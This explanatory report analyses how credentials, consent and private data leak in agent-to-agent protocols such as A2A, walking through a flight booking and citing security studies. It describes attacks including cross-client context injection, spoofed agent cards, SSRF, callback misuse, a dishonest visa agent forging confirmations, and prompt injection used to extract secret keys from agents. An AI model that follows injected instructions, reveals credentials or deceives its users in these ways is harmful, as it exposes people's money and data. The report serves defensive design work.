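# Credential exposure and consent problems in agent-to-agent communication protocols

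## How agents identify themselves, pass on tasks and obtain permission

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling other software, to search a database, send an email or make a payment, for example. An agent-to-agent protocol is a shared set of rules by which agents from different makers find one another and hand over work. The main one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. To act for a person, an agent needs the person's consent. It also needs credentials, which are the keys and tokens that other services accept as proof of permission. When one agent hands a task to another, the credentials and consent must be passed on with it, and A2A leaves much of how this is done to the agents' developers. Sometimes a working credential ends up with the wrong party, or the right party gets one that permits far more than the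 person intended.

Companies want a common protocol because they build agents on different models and platforms, and shared rules spare them from writing a custom connection for each pairing, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains. An older protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), addresses the same problem for connections between agents and tools or data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. Connecting N models to M tools separately takes N × M connectors, but a shared interface reduces the number to N + M, so ten models and fifty tools need 60 connectors instead of 500.

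MCP runs "vertically", from an agent down to its databases and tools, and A2A runs "horizontally", between peer agents, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), the project's own account of where A2A fits. A company's agent might query an internal database through MCP and then use A2A to pass a compliance review to another firm's agent. One program often uses both protocols. MCP also has its own authorization rules, which its maintainers tightened in the version that Soria Parra and Delimarsky announced in July in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026).

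Four other protocols turn up in the security literature:

- ACP, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, did much the same job as A2A and merged into it in August 2025.
- CORAL puts agents from different developers into shared message threads and adds ways to form teams and pay for work.
- ANP, the Agent Network Protocol, is for agents that meet on the open internet, and gives each one an identifier that its owner can prove with a cryptographic key.
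- Agora lets two agents start in ordinary language and then agree on a stricter written format for exchanges they repeat often.

A2A has changed so quickly that the date of any analysis matters. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Version 0.3 followed in July, and version 1.0.0 froze on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A patch, v1.0.1, reportedly came out in May. On 17 August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that also houses MCP. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by its first anniversary, but this figure does not measure how many live systems use it.

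Version 1.0 broke software that supported only 0.3. Ghumare writes that nearly every 2025 guide, including Ghumare's own, now has the individual fields wrong. Patch releases matter much less because agents compare only the first two parts of the version number. Old and new versions also run side by side, and an agent must treat a request with no version header as 0.3. A flaw in a 2025 version may therefore no longer appear in the current specification but still exist in some deployments.

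### API keys and OAuth

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service gives to a customer. The service treats anyone who sends the string as that customer. A typical key has no expiry date and gives access to the whole account. If a customer gives an assistant the key to a travel account, the assistant can do everything the account allows until the customer replaces the key, which also cuts off every other program using it.

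OAuth 2.0, a web standard from 2012, lets people grant access without handing over keys or passwords. One example will illustrate it throughout. A user wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo. Her personal assistant agent can't sell flights, but a travel company's booking agent can. She will pay from her bank account.

OAuth gives each party a role. The user owns the account. The client is the program that wants access to it, here the assistant. The resource server is the service that the client wants to use, here the booking agent. The authorization server is the service that issues access tokens, and in this case the travel company runs it. An access token is a short piece of data that the resource server accepts as proof that its presenter may do certain things. The assistant gets one as follows:

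1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the travel company's authorization server, with its own identifier and a list of the permissions it wants, such as "view bookings" and "create bookings". This list is the scope.
2. The user signs in there. Her password goes to the authorization server and never to the assistant.
3. The authorization server shows her a consent screen, which names the assistant and lists the permissions. She approves or refuses.
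4. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code that works once and expires quickly.
5. The assistant trades the code for an access token, directly with the authorization server. An add-on called PKCE makes it prove, with a secret it invented in step 1, that it is the same program that started the process.
6. The assistant attaches the token to its requests. The booking agent checks that the token is genuine and still valid, that its scope covers the action, and that its audience is right.

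A token's audience is the service it is meant for, and no other service should accept it. The audience therefore limits where the holder can use the token, whereas the scope limits what the holder can do with it. A service that doesn't check the audience still passes every ordinary test, so the omission is easy to miss.

Compared with an API key, the token covers a few actions at one service for a limited time, and the user can usually withdraw it without changing her password. But most access tokens are bearer tokens, which, like API keys, work for anyone who holds them, so a thief with a copy can do whatever the token lets the assistant do.

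Some OAuth tokens are issued without a consent screen. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent ask for tokens obtained through several OAuth procedures, or "flows". The steps above are the authorization code flow. The device code flow also requires the user's approval, given on a second device. In the client credentials flow, a program obtains a token in its own name, without any user taking part. A booking agent that receives such a token can tell which company's software is calling, but cannot tell from the token which of that company's customers wants to go to Oslo, or whether any of them does.

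A2A and OAuth both use the term "client", which causes a lot of confusion. A2A calls the agent that hands over a task the client agent and the agent that receives it the remote agent. In the first handover, the client agent is also the OAuth client. But when the booking agent later needs money from the bank, the booking agent becomes an OAuth client and the bank is the resource server. An agent's role depends on the request, so one agent can hold several roles during a single booking.

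### One booking in six stages

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A v1.0.0 from Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, divides a complete exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination. The booking goes through all six stages.

To discover the booking agent, the assistant fetches its agent card, a document at a fixed address on the travel company's domain that gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the credentials it requires. Fetching the card transfers no credentials, because the card is normally public so that any new client can read it. The assistant then relies completely on the card, although the travel company wrote all of it and a statement such as "Books flights at the lowest fare" is only the company's claim. The company may sign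 the card cryptographically, but signing is optional, and a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. The second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) leaves whoever runs the client to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the signing key with the job.

The card can specify any of five kinds of credential for authentication: an API key, a standard web login or bearer token, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a sign-in layer on top of OAuth), or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates when they connect. If the travel company has chosen OAuth with user approval, the user goes through the consent screen and the authorization server issues a token to the assistant. So far, only the authorization server and the assistant have seen the token, and the bank is not involved.

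Initiation is the first real request. The assistant sends a message such as "Lisbon to Oslo on 14 May, under €250, aisle seat" and attaches the token in the header of the web request, so the booking agent now has the token too. Credentials belong in the header because ordinary server code handles it, while the message goes to the booking agent's language model and may stay in the stored conversation history. A passport number that the airline asks for will probably go in the message, and no token protects it once it has arrived.

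The booking agent can answer a simple question immediately. For anything longer, it creates a task, A2A's unit of work, which has an identifier and a state such as "submitted" or "working". It may also give the task a context identifier, which groups related tasks and messages into one conversation.

During execution, the booking agent searches for flights, perhaps through MCP, using its own credentials for the airlines' systems, which the assistant never sees. A2A gives the assistant three ways to follow the work. It can ask repeatedly or keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen, and in both cases it presents its token again. It can also leave a callback address for the booking agent to contact. With a callback, the booking agent must authenticate to the assistant, so the assistant supplies a credential for it to present when it calls. This lets the assistant's server tell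 real updates from forged ones. The booking agent then holds two secrets from the assistant, one that gives access to the booking service and one that lets it send updates to the assistant's server.

The task is interrupted when the booking agent finds a seat for €231 and cannot continue alone. If it only needs information, such as whether a stop in Copenhagen is acceptable, it asks and waits. To pay, it needs permission, so it moves the task into the authorization-required state, where the task waits for approval or further credentials. The bank's authorization server shows the user its own consent screen and issues a token with the bank as its audience. In a careful design, the bank sends the token directly to the booking agent, and the assistant sees only that the task has paused. Otherwise, the assistant receives the token and pastes it into a message, which leaves copies with the assistant,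 with the booking agent and in the conversation history. The task then returns to the "working" state, and the protocol does not limit how many times it can be interrupted again.

At termination, the booking agent has bought the ticket. It returns the itinerary as an artifact, A2A's name for a task's output, and marks the task completed. Tasks can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. Any further message to a finished task gets an error. No new credentials are sent at this stage, but each existing token stays valid until the expiry time set by its authorization server. Neither the travel company's server nor the bank's has access to information about A2A tasks. If the bank issued a token for thirty days, the booking agent can still use it to spend money four weeks after the task ends.

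### What each party can see

Two features of A2A's design explain most of what the assistant could not observe in that exchange.

The first is opaque execution, which means that agents work together based on what they declare and send each other, without having to reveal their reasoning, memory or tools. This has good commercial reasons. A travel company will not join a network that requires it to show competitors how it finds cheap seats, and the assistant's maker does not want to study the internals of every agent the assistant deals with. But Lotfi and colleagues point out that a client agent cannot verify what a remote agent does with the data and credentials it collects.

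Giving a card number to a remote agent is riskier than typing it into a hotel's website. The user can't watch what happens to the number in either case, but the website runs a fixed program, whereas the agent chooses its steps as it goes. The agent may pass part of the job to a third agent that the user has never heard of. It may also be subject to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. An honest travel company's agent can therefore sometimes do dishonest things, and the assistant can't tell when this is happening.

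Lotfi and colleagues draw a sharp contrast with MCP, whose servers they describe as subordinate tools under the full control of the program that uses them. This description fits a tool on the user's own machine, but it fits much less well when another company hosts the MCP server, which is now common. The two protocols do differ, but the difference is one of degree.

The other feature is hop-by-hop authentication. A hop is one handover in a chain of agents, and A2A checks each hop separately. The booking agent verifies the assistant. If the booking agent then hands the hotel reservation to a hotel agent, the hotel agent verifies only the booking agent. The user gave approval two hops earlier, and the protocol doesn't pass proof of it forward.

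OAuth can partly fill the gap in the first hop. A token from the authorization code flow is tied to the user who approved it, so the booking agent can often work out whose trip it is arranging. But the token's audience is the booking agent, so the hotel agent should refuse it. The booking agent then has to present another credential, which may contain nothing about the user. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, met this problem when they put three specialist agents behind A2A. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, though they would choose A2A again.

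Hop-by-hop checking is reasonable because each company only has to manage credentials for its direct partners, and a hotel agent that never learns the user's name cannot leak it. However, the service at the end of the chain has to decide whether to release money or records when its only evidence is the good standing of the agent that called it.

How much protection builders must add themselves depends on the wording of the rules. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the standard terms of internet standards, in which MUST means required, SHOULD means strongly recommended and MAY means optional. It requires agents to reject requests with missing or invalid credentials and to list only the tasks the caller has a right to see. But Lotfi and colleagues find that many of the critical controls are marked only SHOULD or MAY. Two agents can therefore both follow the specification fully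 and still differ greatly in how well they protect a token.

### Exposure and excessive consent

Exposure means the wrong party gets a usable credential. Suppose the bank's consent screen was precise and the user approved a single payment of €231 to the travel company. The assistant forwards the token in a message, the booking agent's server logs the message, and a contractor with access to the log copies the token before the payment goes through. The contractor can now use the token, even though nothing was wrong with the user's consent.

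Excessive consent means that the right party gets more permission than the user meant to give. For example, a user wants an agent to book her a trip to Oslo, but her bank's consent screen offers only "make payments from your account". She accepts because there is no narrower option. The token goes directly to the booking agent and never leaks. A bug or hostile text on an airline's page then leads the agent to charge €2,310, and the token passes every check the bank runs.

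Credential exposure and consent problems need different fixes. Encrypting the connection, keeping tokens out of messages, and tying a token to a secret key so that a stolen copy is useless all reduce exposure, but none of them would have prevented the €2,310 charge. A narrower permission would have prevented it, but would not keep tokens out of logs.

Credential exposure and consent problems make each other worse. If a contractor has a copy of a user's payment credential that permits only one payment of €231 to one travel company, the copy is worth very little, and nothing once the ticket is paid for. If the credential permits any payment from the account for thirty days, the user can lose her whole balance.

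## How credentials and private data leak through agent cards, messages, stored conversations and callbacks

The contractor could copy a payment token from a log only because someone had sent the token to a place where software keeps records. A2A has several such places. Developers create some of them by ignoring the specification's advice, but others remain even when everyone follows all of it. Lotfi and colleagues counted only weaknesses that persist with every optional safeguard switched on, and found eleven in A2A version 1.0.0. Five are relevant to the leaks described below.

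### Secrets and false claims in agent cards

The simplest leak doesn't require an attack. A developer who wants a partner's agents to connect without setup might paste an API key into the booking agent's card. The card is at a public, predictable address, so anyone who fetches it gets the key.

Version 0.2.1 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from May 2025, only advised against putting plaintext secrets in agent cards, calling it "generally NOT RECOMMENDED", though it required access controls on any card with sensitive contents. Version 1.0.0 still only advises that cards SHOULD NOT include sensitive credentials. That sentence is near the end of a document of about 3,600 lines, in a form for registering the card's web address with the internet's numbering authority, where a developer has little reason to look. Similar advice for extended cards, the fuller versions that an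 agent gives to clients after they authenticate, also covers internal service addresses.

An agent card only has to name the kind of credential a client needs, so it's easy to keep keys out of it. Removing a key after publication is harder, because clients keep cached copies of cards, and the standard address changed from "agent.json" to "agent-card.json" in July 2025, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. A company that removes a key from its new card may still have the old card online at the old address. It must also replace the key, since it can't know who has already copied it.

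An agent card can also cause a leak without containing any secret. The skills it lists are the owner's claims, and A2A has no way to check them. Lotfi and colleagues describe how a dishonest agent can exploit this while obeying every rule of the protocol.

Suppose the user's trip continues from Oslo to a country that requires a visa. Her assistant searches for an agent that handles visas and finds a card that advertises this skill. The assistant authenticates as the card specifies and sends a scan of her passport and three months of bank statements. The dishonest agent keeps the documents, which the user can't revoke as she could a stolen token, and returns a forged confirmation. Every message was valid, so the protocol raises no error, and the assistant may pass the forged confirmation on to the booking agent.

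A signature on the card would not have helped. To verify one, the client fetches the signer's public key and checks that the signature matches both the key and the exact contents of the card. If the client already knows which company owns the key, a valid signature proves that this company published the card. It does not prove that the company can obtain visas, because a company can sign a card that contains false claims.

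A card's signature proves who published it only if the client got the public key from a source it can trust. The signature's header may contain a web address for the key, and version 1.0 lets the client fetch the key from there. An impostor can therefore write a card in an airline's name, sign it with a newly made key, and put that key's address in the header. The signature is valid, and HTTPS doesn't expose the fraud because the client has reached the address it was given, which the impostor controls. Lotfi and colleagues list this gap in key trust as a separate finding but don't work through an attack. A client can protect itself by keeping its own list of trusted providers' keys, but the specification makes this optional (MAY).

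Signing an agent card is optional, so an impostor can skip it. In *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*, the code-security company Semgrep warns that this allows cards to be spoofed and that no central registry exists.

Lotfi and colleagues propose third-party attestation to address false skills. An independent body would sign a statement that ties a skill to a particular agent and signing key for a fixed period. The client would have to check that statement before handing over a sensitive task, using a key from its own trusted list and never one from an address on the card. The software vendor DSR Corporation proposes verifiable credentials for a similar purpose in *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026). Verifiable credentials are cryptographically signed claims, such as a certification or a regulatory status, that an agent can present to others.

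Both proposals need a certifier. A financial regulator could plausibly vouch for a payment agent, but it's hard to see who would vouch for an agent's claim that it finds cheap flights. Attestation also doesn't cover the agent's behaviour, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, so a properly certified visa agent could still sell the passport scan.

The card also contains the address to which the client sends its requests, which creates another risk. In March 2026 amit-raut, a contributor to A2A's Python software kit, reported in *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that version 0.3.25 of the kit used this address without checking it. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Here, the attacker lists a card in a public registry with an address inside the client's company network. The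 request gets through because the client agent is already inside that network.

According to amit-raut, the demonstration extracted credentials when the internal service answered in A2A's message format. Most internal services don't use that format, so fewer targets are exposed than the report's severity score of 9.1 out of 10 might suggest. A maintainer of the kit replied that companies may legitimately run agents at internal addresses, and that whoever writes the discovery code must decide which cards to trust. amit-raut then offered to turn the address check into an optional tool.

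### Tokens inside messages

Under the 2025 A2A specification, pasting a token into a message was one normal way to supply a credential. In version 0.2.1, the remote agent moves the task into the authorization-required state and describes the credential it needs. The client obtains the credential elsewhere and supplies it in its next request. The specification's example is to pass it as data within the A2A message.

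Companies built products on this pattern. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* documents one for A2A version 0.3.0. It runs on a gateway, a server that requests pass through on their way to the remote agent, and works as follows:

1. The gateway searches each request for an access token in a fixed field inside the message. It skips only requests for agent cards.
2. If it finds no token there and has none stored for this user, it replies that the task needs authorization. The reply gives the address of the authorization server and the scope and audience to request.
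3. The client obtains a token and sends it inside a message.
4. The gateway moves the token into the request's authorization header, deletes it from the message and forwards the request.

MuleSoft says the token is deleted at the gateway to prevent leaks, and the deletion does keep it from reaching the remote agent's model or task history. But the client agent has already sent the token in its message by then, so copies may remain in the client's record of the conversation and in any system between the client and the gateway that stores request bodies.

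The gateway also stores the token for later requests so that the user doesn't have to approve again. It stores each token under the subject or email address in the login token that came with the request, or under an identifier for the calling application if the login token has neither. If an assistant serves many customers and its login token identifies only the application, all of them share one entry, and the gateway could attach one customer's bank token to another customer's request. MuleSoft reports no such case, and operators can avoid it by using login tokens that identify each user.

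Tokens in messages are hard to contain because agents copy messages freely. Many logging tools automatically redact the authorization header, but they can't reliably detect a token in the middle of a message. In A2A version 1.0, each task can have a history of its messages, and the remote agent decides which ones to store. A client that later requests the task without setting a limit may get the whole history. The agent may also reuse the conversation as background for later tasks, which puts the token in the model's input each time. A prompt injection that arrives a week later could still extract it.

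Version 1.0 prohibits credentials and personal data in logs "unless required and properly protected", an exception broad enough to allow a good deal of logging.

Version 1.0 reverses the 2025 default for credentials. An agent MUST now arrange to receive them outside the conversation, for example directly from the bank over an encrypted connection. Two agents may still put credentials in messages if they have agreed to do so separately or through an extension, which is an optional addition to the protocol. In that case, the specification recommends (SHOULD) but does not require binding the credential to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting sensitive contents so that no other agent can read them. With both protections in place, a copy in a log would be nearly useless. Agents that still run version 0.3 can keep using the old pattern.

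The new rule also doesn't cover access tokens embedded in download links. In the specification's example of a file exchange, the remote agent returns an edited image as a download link with an access token in its address. Cloud storage services commonly use such links, which usually open the file for anyone who has them. If the booking agent delivers the user's itinerary this way, the link goes wherever the task's output goes, including to any agent further along the chain. The usual defence is to make these links expire within minutes.

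Private data has no separate channel, so the user's passport number also ends up in conversation histories and model context. The practical way to limit this exposure is to send less data. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) gives the example of a vacation booking in which the agent reads the user's full calendar, including her medical appointments, although it only needs to know which dates are free.

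### Conversations without an owner

Because a context identifier ties a conversation together, the user can say "same hotel as last time" and the booking agent can look up which hotel she means. Over several trips, a context may accumulate her preferences, her past approvals and her passport number. A2A binds each task to the client that created it, according to Lotfi and colleagues, but a context has no recorded owner. They describe an attack that follows from this, which they call cross-client context injection. Applied to the booking agent, it goes like this:

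1. The user's assistant has an ongoing conversation with the booking agent under context identifier X.
2. An attacker signs up with the travel company as an ordinary customer and authenticates with genuine credentials.
3. The attacker sends the booking agent a message with context identifier X and no task identifier. Version 1.0 expressly allows a client to start a new task in an existing conversation this way.
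4. The booking agent checks that the context and task identifiers match each other. The message has no task identifier, so the check passes, and the agent creates a new task in context X.
5. The booking agent's model answers with the user's earlier conversation in view, and the answer goes to the attacker.

The attacker's messages stay in the conversation after that answer, and the model reads them the next time the user asks for something. An attacker could use them to change the booking agent's information about her, such as where to send her refunds, and could add more messages later.

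Lotfi and colleagues blame the specification's access rules, which they read as covering tasks only. The wording is somewhat broader, since it refers to "tasks and other resources" and requires an authorization check on every request. But the specification's list of operations that need limits leaves out sending a message. It includes only reading, listing, cancelling and following tasks, and managing their callbacks. The specification also lets each agent define its own authorization model. A developer who checks only that the sender is a valid customer can reasonably claim to have followed the rules.

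The attacker does need to know the context identifier, which can work like a password but has none of the protection passwords usually get. Agents normally generate long random identifiers that nobody could guess, but some accept identifiers that the client made up, such as "oslo-trip", which can be easy to guess. The specification discourages clients from inventing identifiers unless they understand how the agent will handle them. Random identifiers can also leak, because nobody treats them as secret. They appear in messages and callbacks, and one of the specification's examples includes the identifier in a web address, which servers routinely log.

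Sources disagree about who should fix this. Lotfi and colleagues want the specification to change. The March 2026 report in which amit-raut described the card-address flaw also covered context injection in the Python kit. The maintainer replied to the context injection finding that A2A does not require a context to belong to a single user, that developers decide who may enter one, and that the kit can't impose a single policy on all of them. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* similarly attributes the risks of A2A in general to how people implement and use the protocol.

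The maintainer has a point, since a family planning a holiday together may want to share one conversation, but a sensible default can allow for sharing. If a kit lets anyone with a conversation's identifier into it unless the developer remembers to add a check, many developers will build agents without that check.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the agent record the authenticated creator of each context and reject any message from a client unless that client is the creator or the creator has given it access. The agent would have to check this before reading anything from the conversation. In a formal model of the protocol, the attack works under the current rules and fails once the researchers add this one. They have reported the problem to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with them on the specification.

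amit-raut's proposed change to the Python kit would let developers supply a function that identifies each caller, and the kit would then treat the first caller to use a context as its owner. Without that function, the kit would log a warning and allow every caller. Google's automated code reviewer pointed out that the kit would keep its list of owners only in memory, so after a restart an attacker could become a context's owner by being the first to use its identifier. The proposal was still open in April 2026. The Java kit has since gained a hook for authorizing access to tasks, though developers still have to decide what it should check. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1 0 0 CR2 is released* (2026) reports testing the hook over all three of A2A's connection types and with version 0.3.

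### Callbacks and open streams

With a callback, or webhook, the booking agent sends updates to an address the assistant supplied. The updates may include messages and finished results such as the itinerary, and each carries the assistant's callback credential. Whoever controls the address therefore gets the trip details and a working credential for the assistant's server.

A2A does not require the booking agent to check that the callback address belongs to the client that supplied it. Lotfi and colleagues include this among their findings and say it could lead to information disclosure and denial of service, but they don't describe a specific attack. One possibility is request forgery again, where a malicious customer gives the address of a machine inside the travel company's network and the company's own server sends requests to it. A customer could also give a stranger's address for thousands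 of tasks, causing the booking agent to flood it with updates.

The user's own data leaks only if the wrong address gets into her task. A developer could mistype it, or the assistant's maker could let a domain lapse, and someone else could buy it. If the assistant's model fills in the address itself, a prompt injection could change it.

Version 1.0 recommends that agents reject private and local network addresses and, where appropriate, keep lists of permitted addresses. Rejecting private and local addresses stops most forged requests to internal machines, but not callbacks to a public server that belongs to the wrong party. This is probably why the finding holds even if everyone follows all the advice. Many web services that send callbacks first send a random value to the address and wait for the server to return it. This would protect the stranger from the flood, because the stranger's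 server wouldn't return the value. It wouldn't protect the user if an attacker had bought the lapsed domain, because the attacker's server could return the value. To protect the user, the travel company could accept only callback addresses on a domain that the assistant's maker registered in advance, and check from time to time that the maker still owns it.

Under the specification, callback addresses SHOULD use HTTPS, and clients SHOULD create a separate credential for each callback, so that a stolen one exposes only one task's updates. The specification also requires an agent to return a task's callback settings, which can include the callback credential, to any client with access to the task. It contains no instruction to leave the credential out.

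A stream, the open connection that delivers updates as they happen, can outlast the client's permission to receive them. Version 1.0 requires an agent to authenticate every incoming request, but a stream is a single request, so the agent may check the token only when the client connects. Lotfi and colleagues list the resulting leak, in which updates continue after someone has revoked the client's access, but again give no worked example.

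The specification expressly allows several people to follow the same task, and it requires the agent to send every update to all open streams. Suppose the Oslo trip is for work, and a travel coordinator at the user's company follows the booking. The coordinator is fired, and the company revokes the coordinator's token that afternoon. If the stream is still open, the coordinator continues to receive the user's flight times and the address of her hotel until the task ends. That could take days if the task is waiting for an approval, because agents SHOULD keep streams open while they wait for credentials from outside the conversation. (Another passage in the same specification has streams close at that point.)

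The same kind of flaw has appeared in GitLab, a widely used platform where programmers store and review code. Long-lived connections still accepted personal access tokens after their owners had revoked them. Louck and colleagues cite this flaw, which is publicly recorded as CVE-2025-1198.

An agent can close this gap by ending each stream when its token expires and by regularly checking with the authorization server that the token is still valid. Checking every minute would limit the leak to about a minute but would add traffic.

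Callbacks are harder to fix. Under version 1.0, a callback setting MUST persist until the task is complete or somebody deletes it. Read literally, an agent violates the specification if it drops the callback when the client loses access. Whoever revokes a client's token therefore has to delete the client's callbacks too, but the specification doesn't link the two steps.

### Secrets in the model's context

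A model can also reveal a secret that appears in the text it reads, even when the surrounding software stores and forwards only what it should. Louck and colleagues demonstrated this with n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. They gave one agent private information that it needed for its work, along with explicit instructions not to reveal it. They then built a second agent solely to extract that information. The second agent succeeded using manipulative messages and prompt injection, and they note that it didn't need advanced tactics.

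This shows that the attack can work, but not how often. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Louck and colleagues do not report the success rate, the number of attempts or the model. They also describe a setup inside n8n, with no A2A connection between the agents. The choice of protocol hardly matters for this weakness, because the attack needs only a way for one agent to send text to another. Encryption and OAuth would not have stopped it, since the second agent could be an authenticated client.

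Louck and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yi Liu and others, which found that 31 of 36 applications built on language models were vulnerable to prompt injection. Both models and defences have changed a great deal since then.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more recent test, built on Google's A2A sample code. In its small hierarchy, a root agent passes questions about facts to one agent and questions about secrets to another, which holds a secret key and has instructions not to reveal it. The researchers also added an agent that reads files and told it to avoid sensitive ones. One of their prompts asked for the computer's password file and insisted that the file contained nothing sensitive. They ran five trials on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which is far too few trials and too weak a model to estimate how often the agents that companies deploy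 today would give up a key.

The setup illustrates a mistake that stronger models don't remove, which is putting the key in the agent's context and protecting it only with an instruction. Unlike an access control, which makes certain outcomes impossible, an instruction only influences what a model is likely to write. Better models may follow the instruction more reliably, but attackers can keep trying new wording with almost no effort.

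Louck and colleagues conclude that users should not share confidential information with agents at all. This advice is hard to follow for passport numbers if the agent is supposed to book the flight, but it is practical for credentials because the model doesn't need to read them. After the booking agent's model writes a flight search request, ordinary program code can add the airline key to it. Nobody can then get the model to reveal the key, although an attacker might still get it to use the key for the wrong purpose.

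## How tokens come to permit too much for too long

A token issued for one small job can permit far more than the job requires, and for far longer.

### The unsafe booking

In Louck and colleagues' vacation-booking example, the agent that reads the user's whole calendar also gives a booking agent a payment token that is valid for hours or days. The booking agent could use this token to charge the user again later, by accident or on purpose. The scenario is hypothetical, and Louck and colleagues did not measure how long tokens last in any live A2A system.

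A rough way to compare tokens is to multiply the number of actions each one permits by the time for which it is valid. Suppose the user's bank account has 20 saved payees, and the payment token works for all of them for two days, or 2,880 minutes. The booking needs one payment to one payee, and ten minutes is enough to make it. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two factors combine:

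| Token | Payees it can pay | Minutes valid | Exposure (payees × minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and long-lived | 20 | 2,880 | 57,600 |
| Broad and short-lived | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Narrow and long-lived | 1 | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Narrow and short-lived | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Shortening the lifetime cuts the exposure by a factor of 288, and narrowing the scope cuts it by a factor of 20. Doing both cuts it by a factor of 5,760.

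The product is only a rough guide because it treats all actions and all minutes as equal. A €20 payment and a payment that empties the account each count as one action, so limiting the amount may matter more than limiting the payees. Minutes aren't equal either. A contractor who finds a token in last week's log can't use it if it expired after ten minutes, but a program that steals the token as it arrives can spend the money in seconds. A short lifetime therefore mostly protects against thieves who find the token later, while a narrow scope also limits what a thief can do right away.

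A shorter token lifetime would do little to protect the calendar, because an agent can copy every appointment in one request and the copy remains after the token expires. Only a narrower permission, such as access to free dates alone, would have kept the medical appointments private.

### Why a narrow job gets a broad token

A service usually defines its scopes long before a particular user asks for anything. A bank might offer "view accounts" and "make payments", and developers choose from that list when they build an application. The scopes describe what a kind of application does, which is much broader than a single task such as arranging a trip to Oslo.

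AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that in OAuth, registering an application can limit the scopes it may request, and the authorization server decides at approval time which ones to grant. Neither step ties the permission to the purpose of a task or to when the task ends. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, has an interest in highlighting this gap, but its description of OAuth is accurate.

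Google's own A2A service has very coarse scopes. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a program needs one of two scopes to cancel a task, and either one also lets it set the callback address for a task's updates. One of the two, "cloud-platform", covers Google Cloud services in general. These scopes therefore can't limit a token to cancelling tasks, though Google can still restrict the account behind the token through a separate permission system.

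Agents make the problem worse because their developers can't predict which permissions they will need. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, contrasts agents with traditional software, whose developers know which services it will call and can set its scopes before its first request. Agents discover services as they work, and may need a new permission long after the user has started them. An assistant that starts with a flight search may find that the trip also needs a visa, a hotel and a change to the user's calendar.

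The assistant can ask the user each time it needs something new, which is slow and annoying, or it can ask for everything at the start. IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026), another draft, proposes a version of the second approach, in which the agent works out the smallest set of scopes that covers every step of its workflow at one authorization server, and the user approves them together. The stated aim is to reduce repeated approvals while preserving least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

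Least privilege holds here for the workflow as a whole but not for each step. If the agent needs to read email in one step and edit the calendar in another, it can edit the calendar while it reads the email, which a hostile message could exploit. The agent must also correctly predict which scopes it will need. It is likely to request too many, because a missing scope interrupts the work while an extra one causes no visible problem.

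Long lifetimes have a similar cause. A booking that waits overnight for the user's approval will outlast a token that expires after an hour. OAuth's usual solution is a refresh token, a second credential that the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The access token may then last only an hour, but the permission lasts as long as the refresh token works, which can be months. Someone who steals both tokens can often keep renewing the access token until somebody notices and revokes the permission. If the thief has the refresh token, the calculation above should use that token's lifetime.

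### What the 18.5% figure measures

The best count of excessive scopes comes from website logins. In *Everybody's Looking for SSOmething*, Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen (2023) examined buttons such as "Log in with Google", which use OAuth to identify a visitor and can also request other data. They crawled 100,000 popular websites in October 2021 and found OAuth login on 6,211. Of these, 1,151 (18.53%) requested at least one scope beyond the login provider's minimum. The extra scopes included access to the user's birthday and permission to post in the user's name.

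Two papers about agent protocols cite this figure for different claims. In their May 2025 proposal, Louck and colleagues write that 18.5% of OAuth deployments request unnecessary scopes. This slightly overstates the study's finding, because "minimum" in the study means the least data a site can request from a provider, and a dating site, for example, may have a good reason to request a user's age as well.

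The second paper, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, November 2025), cites the same study for the claim that broad tokens "amplify privilege escalation and data leakage probabilities by approximately 18.5%". This is wrong because Dimova and colleagues did not measure leaks or privilege escalation, and a share of websites can't be converted into an increase in the probability of a leak. The November figure is therefore not a usable estimate of how much broad scopes raise the risk.

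Dimova and colleagues did test separately whether sites needed the extra data. They chose 100 of the sites that asked for more than the minimum, cut each request down to the minimum, and tried to log in:

- On 65 sites, the login worked as before.
- On 24 sites, the login worked, but the site then asked the user for the missing information. Eight of these asked for it even when the researchers had granted the full request.
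- On 11 sites, the login failed or an error message appeared.

Most of these sites therefore did not need the extra scopes for login. The researchers checked only the page that followed login, so some sites may have used the data elsewhere.

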